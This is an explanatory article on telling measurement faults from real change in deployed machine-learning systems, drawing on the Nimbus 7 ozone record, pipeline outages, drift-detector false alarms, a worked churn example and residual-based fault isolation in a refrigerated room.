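# Telling Measurement Faults from Real Change in Deployed AI Systems

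## Two explanations for the same changed reading

A deployed AI system works from recorded data: temperatures from a sensor, prices from a database, diagnoses that doctors enter, scores that a grader gives. When those data start to differ from earlier ones, either the world has changed (a real change) or something that measures it has broken (a measurement fault). Engineers usually update the model after a real change and repair whatever broke after a measurement fault, so they need to know which has happened. Leest and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* that standard monitoring detects shifts in the data, but people often have to trace the cause by hand.

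The difficulty is older than machine learning. A well-known case comes from atmospheric science, and the version most people have heard is partly wrong.

### Ozone readings that looked like instrument errors

In October 1978 NASA launched the Nimbus 7 satellite, which carried two instruments for measuring ozone from ultraviolet light. Software converted their measurements into the total amount of ozone above a place, using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in those profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU), where one unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), written by two NASA scientists who worked on the data, explains that the software could not reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged them.

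NASA's software flagged the very low ozone values over Antarctica but never deleted them, according to Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team. It marked values below 180 DU as possibly in error, which he thought a reasonable check because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983. McPeters gave this account in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990), by a statistician who had looked for evidence behind a popular story. In that story, the software deleted the low values, and NASA found the ozone hole in its own archive only after Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had published ground measurements in May 1985. Statisticians repeated it as a warning about automatic rejection of outliers. McPeters traced it to a television interview in which a colleague who had not been involved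 in the processing gave a wrong answer.

The team's next steps were close to a textbook diagnosis. Processing ran about nine months behind, so they didn't reach the October 1983 data until mid-1984, when they found a sudden jump in the number of flags. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but ruled that out. They then looked for an independent measurement, and the only ground readings they could get came from the South Pole station, a source they trusted. Those readings showed a normal 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. But the South Pole readings were wrong because the station's observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths. This error made a real change look like a satellite fault. Bhartia and McPeters report that data the station sent directly to the team in October 1984 did agree with the satellite. In December the team submitted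 a conference abstract, five months before Farman's paper came out.

Farman gave a less favorable account in an oral-history interview, which a reader quotes in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). He said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that no one was looking. Most of the detail in NASA's defense comes from the NASA team itself, which had a reputation to protect, but the date of the abstract supports the team's claim to have noticed before Farman published. Farman agreed that the team had not deleted the data, saying "at least they didn't delete it".

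Schmidt attributes the delay more to poor communication than to misplaced trust in an algorithm. Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. The range of the standard profiles still mattered, because they were based on past ozone levels and a true value outside that range could only appear as doubtful. The flagged values were still in the archive, so the team could extrapolate new profiles below 200 DU and reprocess the readings.

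### A failed lookup that looked like data

Engineers at Google had the reverse problem. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a case based on a real outage, which Colyer (2019) retells in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. A model trained every day on the previous day's queries. An upstream request for one of the model's inputs began to fail for some queries and returned the error code −1 instead of the value. The field accepted any whole number, so −1 raised no alarm. The next day, the model trained on those records and learned −1 as a normal value for that input. Its predictions got worse for the affected traffic.

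The users and their queries had not changed, but the current data were wrong. Retraining moved the model towards those data, just as it would have after a real change.

This is a routine hazard wherever retraining is automatic. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe a large technology company that retrains each model several times a week on tables with tens of thousands of input columns, some of which are almost always corrupt because of engineering bugs. They call a day's data corrupted if a model retrained on it then performs worse. Blocking all retraining would keep out corrupted data, but the models in use would soon become outdated. A false alarm that blocks good data therefore does harm too, as it would have in 1984 if NASA had dismissed its satellite as faulty.

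### Why the remedies differ

Suppose a company forecasts electricity demand from outdoor temperature, and its thermometer starts to read 3 °C too high. Replacing the thermometer solves the problem, and the old model works as well as before. Retraining may also seem to solve it, because the model can learn to associate a recorded 23 °C with the demand of a 20 °C day. But when a technician later fixes the thermometer, the retrained model will treat a 20 °C day as if it were 17 °C. Google's −1 was worse than a constant offset because the error code erased the information the model needed, and retraining could not recover it.

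Now suppose the thermometer is fine and the summer really is 3 °C hotter. If an engineer adjusts the readings to match last year's, the forecaster's data will no longer show the extra heat. If people have also changed how they use electricity in hot weather, the model needs new data, and working on the thermometer won't help.

*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a hypothetical measurement fault in which a model's errors rise after a sensor is replaced. Recalibration shows that the new sensor adds a constant offset, and the paper finds no reason to revise the model once engineers subtract it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls adapting to corrupted data "an error rather than a repair". Automatic systems do not always distinguish corrupted data from real change. The detectors in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging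 Wireless Applications* (2025) flag any kind of drift large enough to warrant retraining, so a failing radio receiver could trigger the same response as one moved to a new room.

### Terms

The electricity forecaster can supply an example for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | A quantity as it is in the world | The air outside is at 20 °C |
| Recorded value | The number the system receives for it | The forecaster receives 23 |
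| Recording process | Everything between the true value and the recorded value: sensor, software, table joins, human or AI graders | The thermometer, its radio link, the unit conversion and the database |
| Measurement fault | An unintended change in the recording process, while the true value may be unchanged | The thermometer starts to read 3 °C high |
| Real change | A change in the world that the system measures or predicts | A heatwave arrives |
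| Reference data | Earlier data, with known outcomes, from a period when the system was working acceptably | Two past years of temperatures and demand, when forecasts were accurate |
| Distribution shift | Any difference between the statistics of current recorded data and those of reference data, whatever the cause | Recorded July temperatures average 3 °C more than in the reference years |
| Covariate shift | A change in how often inputs occur | Hot days become more common, but a hot day brings the same demand as before |
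| Concept shift | A change in which outcomes go with given inputs | Households buy air conditioners, so a 30-degree day brings more demand |
| Adaptation | Changing the model, by retraining, reweighting or recalibration, to fit current data | Engineers retrain the forecaster on this summer's records |

"Recalibration" is a trap here. Recalibrating a thermometer is a repair; recalibrating a model, by adjusting its outputs to match recent outcomes, is adaptation.

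*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the standard definitions of covariate shift and concept shift. In a covariate shift, *p(x)*, the distribution of inputs *x*, changes while *p(y|x)*, the distribution of outcomes *y* for a given input, stays the same. In a concept shift, *p(y|x)* changes and *p(x)* does not. In practice, both distributions often change together.

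These definitions do not show what caused a shift, because both covariate shift and concept shift can come from either a measurement fault or a real change. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings and a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as causes of covariate shift, along with heavier rain and fog. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of digital twins (computer models that run alongside a physical system and take in its data), names sensor degradation, new process settings and ageing equipment as causes of concept drift, another name for concept shift.

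Both lists are valid, because the definitions apply to the recorded numbers, whether or not they are accurate. When the thermometer reads 3 °C high, the distribution of recorded temperatures shifts up by 3 degrees. The relation between recorded temperature and demand also changes, because days recorded as 23 °C now have the demand that used to go with 20 °C. Someone who sees only the records finds a change in both *p(x)* and *p(y|x)*, even though the weather and the customers have not changed.

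*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) follows common usage and calls any change in *p(y|x)* "real drift". The faulty thermometer would produce real drift in that sense, but no real change in the sense used here. According to the survey, drift can start in the observed process, in its environment or in the sensors, and the right response may be to replace a sensor or to adapt the system.

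### The instruments of an AI system

Besides obvious instruments such as thermometers, a deployed system usually depends on several that people are less used to thinking of as instruments, and each can go wrong in a way that resembles a real change. A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects, converts and joins records before the model sees them. Outcome labels are records of what happened, which engineers compare with the model's predictions. Graders are people or AI models that score a system's output, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.

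| Instrument | Typical fault | Real change that can look the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sensor | Bias: every reading is 3 °C too high | Warmer weather |
| Physical sensor | Stuck value: the sensor repeats one number whatever happens | A temperature that really is steady |
| Data pipeline | Stale table: a nightly update stops, and the model keeps receiving last month's prices | Prices that have stopped moving |
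| Outcome labels | Changed label definition: a hospital widens its criteria for a disease, and recorded cases rise | The disease is spreading |
| Grader or benchmark | Changed grader: a stricter AI model takes over the scoring, and scores fall | The system's answers have got worse |

The hospital presumably changed its criteria on purpose. The change is still a measurement fault for a model whose operators neither intended nor expected it, because the recorded cases now mean something different while the patients are the same. Hodge and colleagues would class it as a concept shift, which is statistically correct but doesn't help in deciding what to do about it.

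Pipelines deserve more suspicion than they tend to get. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the work being spread over many machines. That is one pipeline at one company, and an outage is not always a measurement fault, but the finding fits the case of the failed lookup. It also fits Leest and colleagues' observation that, in organisations, one team maintains the pipeline, another looks after the model, and a third uses the predictions. The people who notice a problem may therefore be unable to see where it began.

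### When both causes act together

Both explanations can be true at once, as they were for the Nimbus 7 satellite. Its instruments recorded a real collapse of springtime ozone over Antarctica while a diffuser plate that two of them shared was degrading. The satellite data archived as of 1987 rested on wrong assumptions about how fast the plate was degrading, and reports based on those data put the worldwide loss of ozone at about 1% a year since 1979. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA and other agencies formed in 1986, reanalysed the record and rejected that figure. With ground stations as the standard, the loss from October 1978 to October 1985 was 2 or 3%, some of it probably due to the solar cycle. At 1% a year it would have been about 7%, so more than half of the apparent global loss came from the instrument.

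The rest of the change was real. A later revision of the satellite record, *Global average ozone change from November 1978 to May 1990*, found a decrease of 3.5% over eleven years, which agreed with the average from 39 ground stations. A single verdict on all the satellite's readings would have been wrong about either Antarctica or the rest of the globe. Some machine-learning researchers now plan for faults and real change occurring together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests how data faults affect a model while the population it serves is also changing.

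A measurement fault can also cause a real change. Early in 2022 Unity, a company that makes software for building games and sells advertising inside them, found that its advertising revenue had slowed sharply. On Unity's *Q1 FY2022 Earnings Call* (2022) its chief executive gave two reasons. A fault in the platform had made its tool for finding likely players less accurate, and part of its training data had lost its value, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer. Unity put the cost of the two problems at about $110 million for the year and did not say how much was due to each. Forbes (2022) reported that advertisers who saw worse results then began to spend less. This drop in spending was real, so a model that predicted advertisers' budgets would have been right to learn from it, even though the cause was a fault. Fixing the fault did not immediately bring the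 money back. The chief executive expected revenue to recover only after Unity had rebuilt the data and retrained the models on them, and customers had begun to increase their spending again.

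## Why the changed data alone cannot show the cause

Unity's revenue figures could show that advertising had slowed, but not why. Similarly, a system that receives only recorded values can't tell whether a change came from the world or from the recording process. Every value combines the effects of both, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

### Two factors, one result

Write X for the true value and X* for the recorded value. The distribution of recorded values is then

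P(X*) = ∫ P(X*|X) P(X) dX

Here P(X) is how often each true value occurs, and P(X*|X) is how often the recording process turns a given true value into each recorded value. The integral adds up all the ways a recorded value can arise. A real change alters P(X), and a measurement fault alters P(X*|X). But monitoring software receives only P(X*), and different combinations of P(X) and P(X*|X) can produce the same P(X*).

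*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose a yes-or-no field reads "yes" in 25% of records. The true share could be 25%, or it could be 50% with half of the yeses wrongly recorded as "no". The records look the same either way, however many there are.

One regional healthcare provider's records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium, without the provider being told. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even if no one else got vaccinated.

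*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates the same two factors for scans. It adds a variable for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. This distinguishes a new scanner, which changes how anatomy becomes an image, from a new mix of patients. Either one can change the images, so the images alone cannot show which occurred.

### A worked example

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. One input is recent listening activity, which the pipeline gets by matching users to their listening events in a table join. If the identifiers don't match, the pipeline fills in zero. Recorded activity can therefore fall because people listen less or because the join has failed.

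A model's performance after a change in the data can depend heavily on what caused the change, as an invented example shows. In the reference data, 10% of users have zero activity, and 60% of them leave, compared with 10% of other users. In the current data, 55% of users have zero recorded activity. The table compares three explanations for this increase, using a simple model that predicts that every user with a recorded zero will leave. The last row gives the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of predicted leavers who do leave) with recall (the share of actual leavers it predicted).

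| | Reference data | Users became inactive | Join failed | Some of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who are really inactive | 10% | 55% | 10% | 25% |
| Rows that the failed join set to zero | 0% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Users recorded as inactive | 10% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| All users who will leave | 15% | 37.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Recorded zeros who will leave | 60% | 60% | 19% | 33% |
| F1 score of the model | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

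If users really became inactive, the 55% who are now inactive will leave at the 60% rate and the 45% who are still active will leave at the 10% rate, so 37.5% of all users will leave. If the join instead zeroed half the rows at random, it made half of the 90% who were active look inactive. Those 45 points, added to the original 10, also bring the recorded inactive share to 55%. Nobody's behavior has changed in this case, so 15% of all users will leave, as before. Out of every 100 users, the recorded zeros now include 10 inactive users, of whom 6 will leave, and 45 active users, of whom 4.5 will leave. The leaving rate among recorded zeros is therefore 10.5 out of 55, or about 19%.

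The last column shows one of infinitely many combinations that give 55%. Even if the company is sure that inactivity has not fallen, the share of users about to leave could be anywhere from 15% to 37.5%, so the company might spend heavily on discounts for people who did not plan to leave.

As with the faulty thermometer, the type of shift does not reveal the cause. When users really become inactive, users with a recorded zero still have a 60% chance of leaving, so this is pure covariate shift. When the join fails, that chance drops to 19%, which is concept shift. Someone who took concept shift as a sign that the world had changed would therefore mistake the failed join for a real change.

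The type of shift a fault resembles can also depend on what the pipeline records. Suppose the pipeline flags each row whose join failed. Zhou and colleagues prove that such flags turn the problem into covariate shift if values go missing at random, or in a way that depends only on other inputs that are always complete. Flagged and unflagged zeros are then different inputs. In the example, the leaving rate is 60% for rows with unflagged zeros and 15% for rows with flagged ones. Only the frequency of flags has changed, so the same fault that looked like concept shift without the flags now looks like covariate shift.

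### Clues within the data

Real systems record many columns, and the pattern across them can hold clues. A join that fails at random affects keen listeners as often as casual ones, whereas a real loss of interest would probably start with the casual ones. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. One team described a shift in its model's predictions that affected every customer group, though in different ways. The breadth of the shift was an early hint of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an upstream outage. The hint was useful because the team already knew, from sources other than the shifted data, that real events such as a national holiday tend to affect some groups more than others.

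Even a method that works well on unlabeled data also depends on outside knowledge. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the type of shift in X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs without new diagnoses. Their procedure estimates how common the disease is in the new images and resamples the reference images to match. If the difference between the two sets disappears, the procedure attributes the shift to disease prevalence. If the difference remains, the procedure attributes it to a change in the images themselves, then tests whether prevalence has changed too. With 500 test images, it correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence changes and 89% of changes in scanner or image source.

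This is useful because the correction for one type of shift can make a model worse under another. But the procedure classes both a new scanner and a new proportion of female patients as covariate shift, so it can tell some real changes apart but can't tell a change in the patients from a change in the recording process. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding metadata about patients and scans.

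### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Engineers often want to know how well a model is doing before they learn the actual outcomes. Two common methods combine old records that include outcomes with new records that don't. Each method is sound if the user has correctly guessed why the data changed.

Importance weighting gives each reference record a weight equal to the frequency of its inputs now, divided by their frequency in the reference data. The estimated error of a model *f* is the weighted average of its old mistakes:

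estimated error = average over reference records of [ p_now(x) / p_ref(x) ] × [ 1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ]

In the streaming example, each user with zero activity gets a weight of 55/10 = 5.5 and each active user gets 45/90 = 0.5. The method assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and that the reference data contain every kind of input that now occurs. It therefore treats users newly recorded with zero activity like those recorded with zero before, and estimates an F1 score of 0.71. This estimate is correct if users became inactive, but if the join failed, the true score is 0.30.

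Optimal transport pairs old records with new ones instead. It measures how far apart the records in each possible pair are, usually by the squared distance between their inputs, and finds the pairing with the lowest total that uses every record on both sides. Each new record then takes its partner's known outcome. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to estimate how much a shift has harmed a model and through which inputs. In the streaming example, this pairing leaves the 10 inactive users in every hundred where they are and moves 45 active ones to zero, along with their outcomes. The resulting F1 estimate of 0.30 is right if the join failed but wrong if users really lost interest.

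The assumption here is that the shift changed the inputs but not the outcomes. This is reasonable for a dirty camera lens, because a smudged picture of a 4 is still a picture of a 4. When Decker and colleagues simulated camera faults and changes in lighting, more than 85% of the outcomes carried over in this way were correct. They also prove that if the shift changes a record's outcome probabilities by at most ε, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε, for losses between 0 and 1. When a listener really becomes inactive, their chance of leaving rises from 10% to 60%, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

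*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tests both methods in this situation with data from a real streaming service. It trains a model to predict which users will leave, then creates three scenarios. The first simulates a change in behavior by sampling more low-activity users. The second simulates a join failure by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The third combines the two. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 random draws, next to a baseline that assumes the score has not changed.

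| Scenario | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method beat the baseline only when its assumption about the cause was true, and did worse than the baseline otherwise. An error of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes an estimate useless. When both changes happened together, doing nothing was the best of the three options. One likely reason is that the changes can offset each other. In the worked example, a real loss of interest raises the F1 score and a failed join lowers it, so the mixture leaves it almost where it started (0.46 against 0.48). A steady score can therefore hide two large changes. The test used one model, one dataset and simulated changes, so the error sizes may not carry over to other systems, but the pattern follows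 from the methods' assumptions. The paper's own method uses records from the pipeline to reproduce both kinds of change at once.

If two situations supply the same old records, the same model and the same new inputs, any calculation on them must return the same answer for both, so no estimator can be right in both cases of the example, where the correct answers are 0.71 and 0.30. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine a single relation between inputs and outcomes. They also offer a practical estimator, based on the model's confidence, that was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on a wide range of shifts, though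 they say it must also fail on some.

Adapting a model to changed data also requires a guess about why the data changed. Zhou and colleagues derive a correction for models whose inputs go missing more often than before, assuming that the world itself has stayed the same. The correction worked well in simulations. They then tested it on intensive-care records from two hospitals, training a model to predict deaths at one and applying it at the other, in both directions. They scored the models by the chance that a patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The unadjusted model scored 0.593 in one direction and 0.576 in the other, while the adjusted versions scored between 0.511 and 0.556. Zhou and colleagues note that the two hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their record-keeping.

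### What a drift detector tests

Most monitoring software looks for shifts with a two-sample test, which compares a batch of current data with a sample of reference data. The test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance if both samples came from the same distribution. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 5%, the software raises an alarm. Hinder and colleagues, in the survey cited above, show that drift is equivalent to a statistical dependence between the data and the time of recording, a definition that does not include a cause.

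The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a common choice for a single column, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the streaming example, with all active users at the same level, the largest gap is 45 percentage points and occurs at zero, whether listeners lost interest or the join failed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many columns at once. It compares the similarity of records within each sample to the similarity of records across the two samples. To judge whether the result could be chance, the software shuffles the records between the samples many times and repeats the calculation. MMD can detect changes in the relations between columns that a KS test on each column would miss. However, an alarm from either test means only that the two samples probably differ in distribution.

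A test can also flag a change when the underlying distribution has stayed the same. In experiments without any shift, Roschewitz and colleagues found false alarms in about 5% of tests for most datasets, as the 5% significance threshold implies. At that rate, a test run once a day gives about 18 false alarms a year, and a team that tests a hundred columns separately every day should expect about five a day.

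In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 simulated days. He drew each day's batch at random from the same 14-column census data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. He repeated this with five random seeds and with batches of 50 to 500 records. In a separate test with 200 records a day, he gradually increased the recorded ages by up to 20 years and measured the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm.

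| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30: 50 records | 100 records | 150 records | 200 records | 300 records | Days detected, 20-year shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
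| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% |

The PSI, which is popular in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and adds up the differences between each bin's old and new shares. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. With ten bins, chance alone produces an index of roughly 9 divided by the number of records, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. That is close to the threshold, so with 14 columns to check, at least one will nearly always cross it. MMD raised few false alarms, but with its default settings it also missed a 20-year shift in age.

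The low false alarm counts for the other tests may be unreliable. A test with a 5% threshold should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but three of the detectors stayed well below that. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are many tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but his tables list identical counts with and without it. The PSI result is large enough to hold despite these problems.

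In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, practitioners found it easy to detect shifts but hard to tell technical failures from harmless change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that existing tools largely automate detecting problems, but investigating them still takes a good deal of human work. There is little evidence on what helps, because only nine of the 78 sources it reviewed that presented a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production.

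### What can break the tie

To choose between the explanations, the streaming company needs information that would differ between them.

One source of further evidence is a separate measurement of the same activity. For example, the servers that deliver the music may keep their own count of songs played, which doesn't pass through the join. If that count is steady while recorded activity collapses, the join is the more likely cause. The CDC figures provided a similar check on the hospital's vaccination records.

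Logs of how the data was processed are often easier to get, because much pipeline software already produces them. They include whether each join succeeded, how old a table was when the model used it, and which version of the code ran. If failed joins rose from 0% to 50%, that would account for the whole increase in zeros.

Later outcomes also help separate the two cases, since 60% of the users with recorded zeros will leave if the zeros are real, compared with 19% if they come from a measurement fault. A rate of 19% would not prove a fault, because inactive users might have become more loyal. In the streaming data, the outcome also comes 37 days after the prediction, because the model predicts seven days before a subscription expires and a user counts as lost only after 30 days without renewing.

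The company could get an answer sooner by testing the pipeline with known inputs, such as ten test accounts that play music every day. If the join is zeroing half of all rows at random, the chance that the pipeline records all ten accounts correctly is 1 in 1,024. This test covers only the part of the recording process that the test accounts' data passes through.

The last kind of information is how often each cause occurs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing the data are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times more likely the data are under a fault than under a real change. When the data are equally likely under both, the odds don't change. If 15 of the last 20 such drops came from failed joins, the chance of a fault is 75% before anyone investigates. A sudden drop can make a fault more likely still, because a join can fail overnight, while half a customer base rarely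 loses interest that fast.

Few organizations seem to have published such rates. Data-integrity problems were the main type of internal failure in six of the seven focus groups, which is a reason to check the pipeline early. But that is a count of focus groups rather than alarms, and it doesn't compare internal failures with real changes.

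## How redundant measurements separate faults from real change

The streaming company could check its listening records against the servers' own count of songs played. Engineers who look after machinery often build in such checks from the start, using redundancy, which means having two or more ways to obtain the same quantity. They turn each comparison into a residual, a number that stays near zero while a known relation between the measurements holds. Many real changes move the related measurements together and leave the residuals near zero, but a fault in one instrument moves every residual that depends on it away from zero.

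### A cold store with two thermometers

Suppose a model predicts how long food will keep in a refrigerated room. The room is at 4 °C and the outside air is at 20 °C. Heat leaks in at 0.5 kW for every degree of difference, and the cooling unit must remove it at the same rate to hold the room steady. The cooling power E, in kilowatts, therefore depends on the room temperature T:

E = 0.5(20 − T)

At 4 °C this gives 8 kW. The room has two thermometers, T1 and T2, and a meter for the cooling power. Their readings give three residuals:

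r1 = T1 − T2

r2 = E − 0.5(20 − T1)

r3 = E − 0.5(20 − T2)

One day T1 rises from 4 to 7. The food will spoil sooner if the room has really warmed, but not if the thermometer is wrong. The table gives the readings and residuals in six situations, once the room's temperature has settled. In the last column, 1 marks a residual that has moved away from zero.

| What happened | T1 | T2 | E | r1 | r2 | r3 | Pattern |
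| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| The room warms to 7 °C | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| T1 reads 3 °C high | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 110 |
| T2 reads 3 °C high | 4 | 7 | 8 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 101 |
| Insulation worsens, so 0.6 kW leaks in per degree | 4 | 4 | 9.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 011 |
| The power meter reads 1.6 kW high | 4 | 4 | 9.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 011 |

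T1 rises from 4 to 7 in both the second and third rows, so someone watching only T1 couldn't tell the two cases apart. The residuals differ because real warming also raises T2 and reduces the cooling power. A fault signature is the pattern engineers expect from a particular fault, so 110 is the signature of a fault in T1.

With only two thermometers, a large r1 would show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. NASA's ozone team had the same problem when the satellite and the South Pole station gave different values. In the cold store, the power meter provides a third estimate of the room temperature, since the relation also gives T = 20 − 2E. Each residual compares two of the three estimates, so the faulty estimate is the one that both nonzero residuals share.

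### Why a real change cancels out

The patterns do not depend on the numbers in the example. Measure both temperatures relative to the outside air and write the true values as a list, x = (T1 − 20, T2 − 20, E). At 4 °C this is (−16, −16, 8). Each residual multiplies these three values by fixed coefficients and adds up the results:

| | T1 − 20 | T2 − 20 | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
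| r2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| r3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Call this grid of coefficients B. With true values, each row adds up to zero at any room temperature, so Bx = 0. Faulty instruments add errors Δx, and the system receives x + Δx. The residuals are then

B(x + Δx) = Bx + BΔx = BΔx

The true values drop out, leaving only the errors. The columns of B also contain the fault signatures. The column for T1 has nonzero entries only for r1 and r2, so its signature is 110. *Partial PCA-Based Optimal Structured Residual Design for Fault Isolation* (Cao and Gertler, 2004) gives the same derivation for any system whose outputs are fixed linear combinations of its inputs.

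The cancellation is most useful when a fault changes the world as well as the records. Suppose the thermostat is connected to T1, which starts to read 3 °C high. The thermostat cools the room until T1 shows 4 again, when the room is really at 1 °C. T1's records now look normal, so a drift detector on that column would find nothing. T2 has dropped to 1 and the cooling power has risen to 9.5 kW, and both changes are real. The residuals are 3, 1.5 and 0, the same as when the room stayed at 4 °C, so they still identify T1 as the faulty sensor.

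### When the relation itself changes

The derivation assumes that Bx = 0 remains true. Worse insulation breaks that assumption even when every instrument works properly. A warmer room and worse insulation are both real changes, but the residuals stay at zero only when the room gets warmer.

A designer who lists only the instruments that can fail will read 011 as a broken power meter, and the company will replace a good meter while its walls keep leaking. To prevent this, the table of signatures also needs a column for each way the relation itself might change. In the cold store, the new column is identical to the meter's, so the company at least knows that it can't tell a broken meter from leaking walls.

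Waiting for different weather may help. If the outside air cools to 10 °C, the difference from the room falls from 16 degrees to 6, and the effect of the worse insulation on r2 and r3 falls from 1.6 kW to 0.6 kW. A meter with a constant error would still read 1.6 kW too high. But a meter that reads 20% too high would be off by 1.6 kW on the warm day and 0.6 kW on the cool one, which matches the effect of the insulation. Different weather can't distinguish those two explanations, so the company needs another measurement, such as a second power meter, E2. The residual r4 = E − E2 moves away from zero if the first meter is faulty and stays at zero if the insulation is worse.

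Varga (2018), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, gives a general condition for detecting a fault while ignoring disturbances, which are unknown influences such as wind on an aircraft:

rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d

Here G_d describes how disturbances can affect the measurements, G_f describes how the fault affects them, and the rank is the number of independent directions those effects span. So a fault is detectable only if no combination of disturbances can produce the same effect on the measurements.

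Because of this condition, each further kind of real change that a monitor must tolerate uses up some of its redundancy. A warming of 1 °C moves the readings (T1, T2, E) by (1, 1, −0.5). A fault in T1 moves them along (1, 0, 0), which warming alone can't do. Suppose the company also wants to ignore every change in insulation, which moves the readings along (0, 0, 1). A fault in the only power meter moves them in the same direction, so it becomes undetectable. The only remaining usable residual is r1, which can't show which thermometer is wrong.

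### From a residual to an alarm

In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky divided failure detection into two stages, generating residuals and making decisions. "Analytical redundancy" is their name for redundancy that comes from a known relation instead of duplicate sensors, such as the relation between temperature and cooling power. They argued that a system's robustness depends on the design of its residuals.

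The decision stage is necessary because real residuals are never exactly zero. The usual test raises an alarm when the size of a residual reaches a threshold. If each thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the errors combine to give r1 a standard deviation of 0.28 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.576 standard deviations, or 0.73 °C, gives a false alarm on 1% of readings. With one reading a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day. The test is also poor at finding small faults. If T1 reads 0.3 °C too high, r1 crosses the threshold on only about 6.5% of readings.

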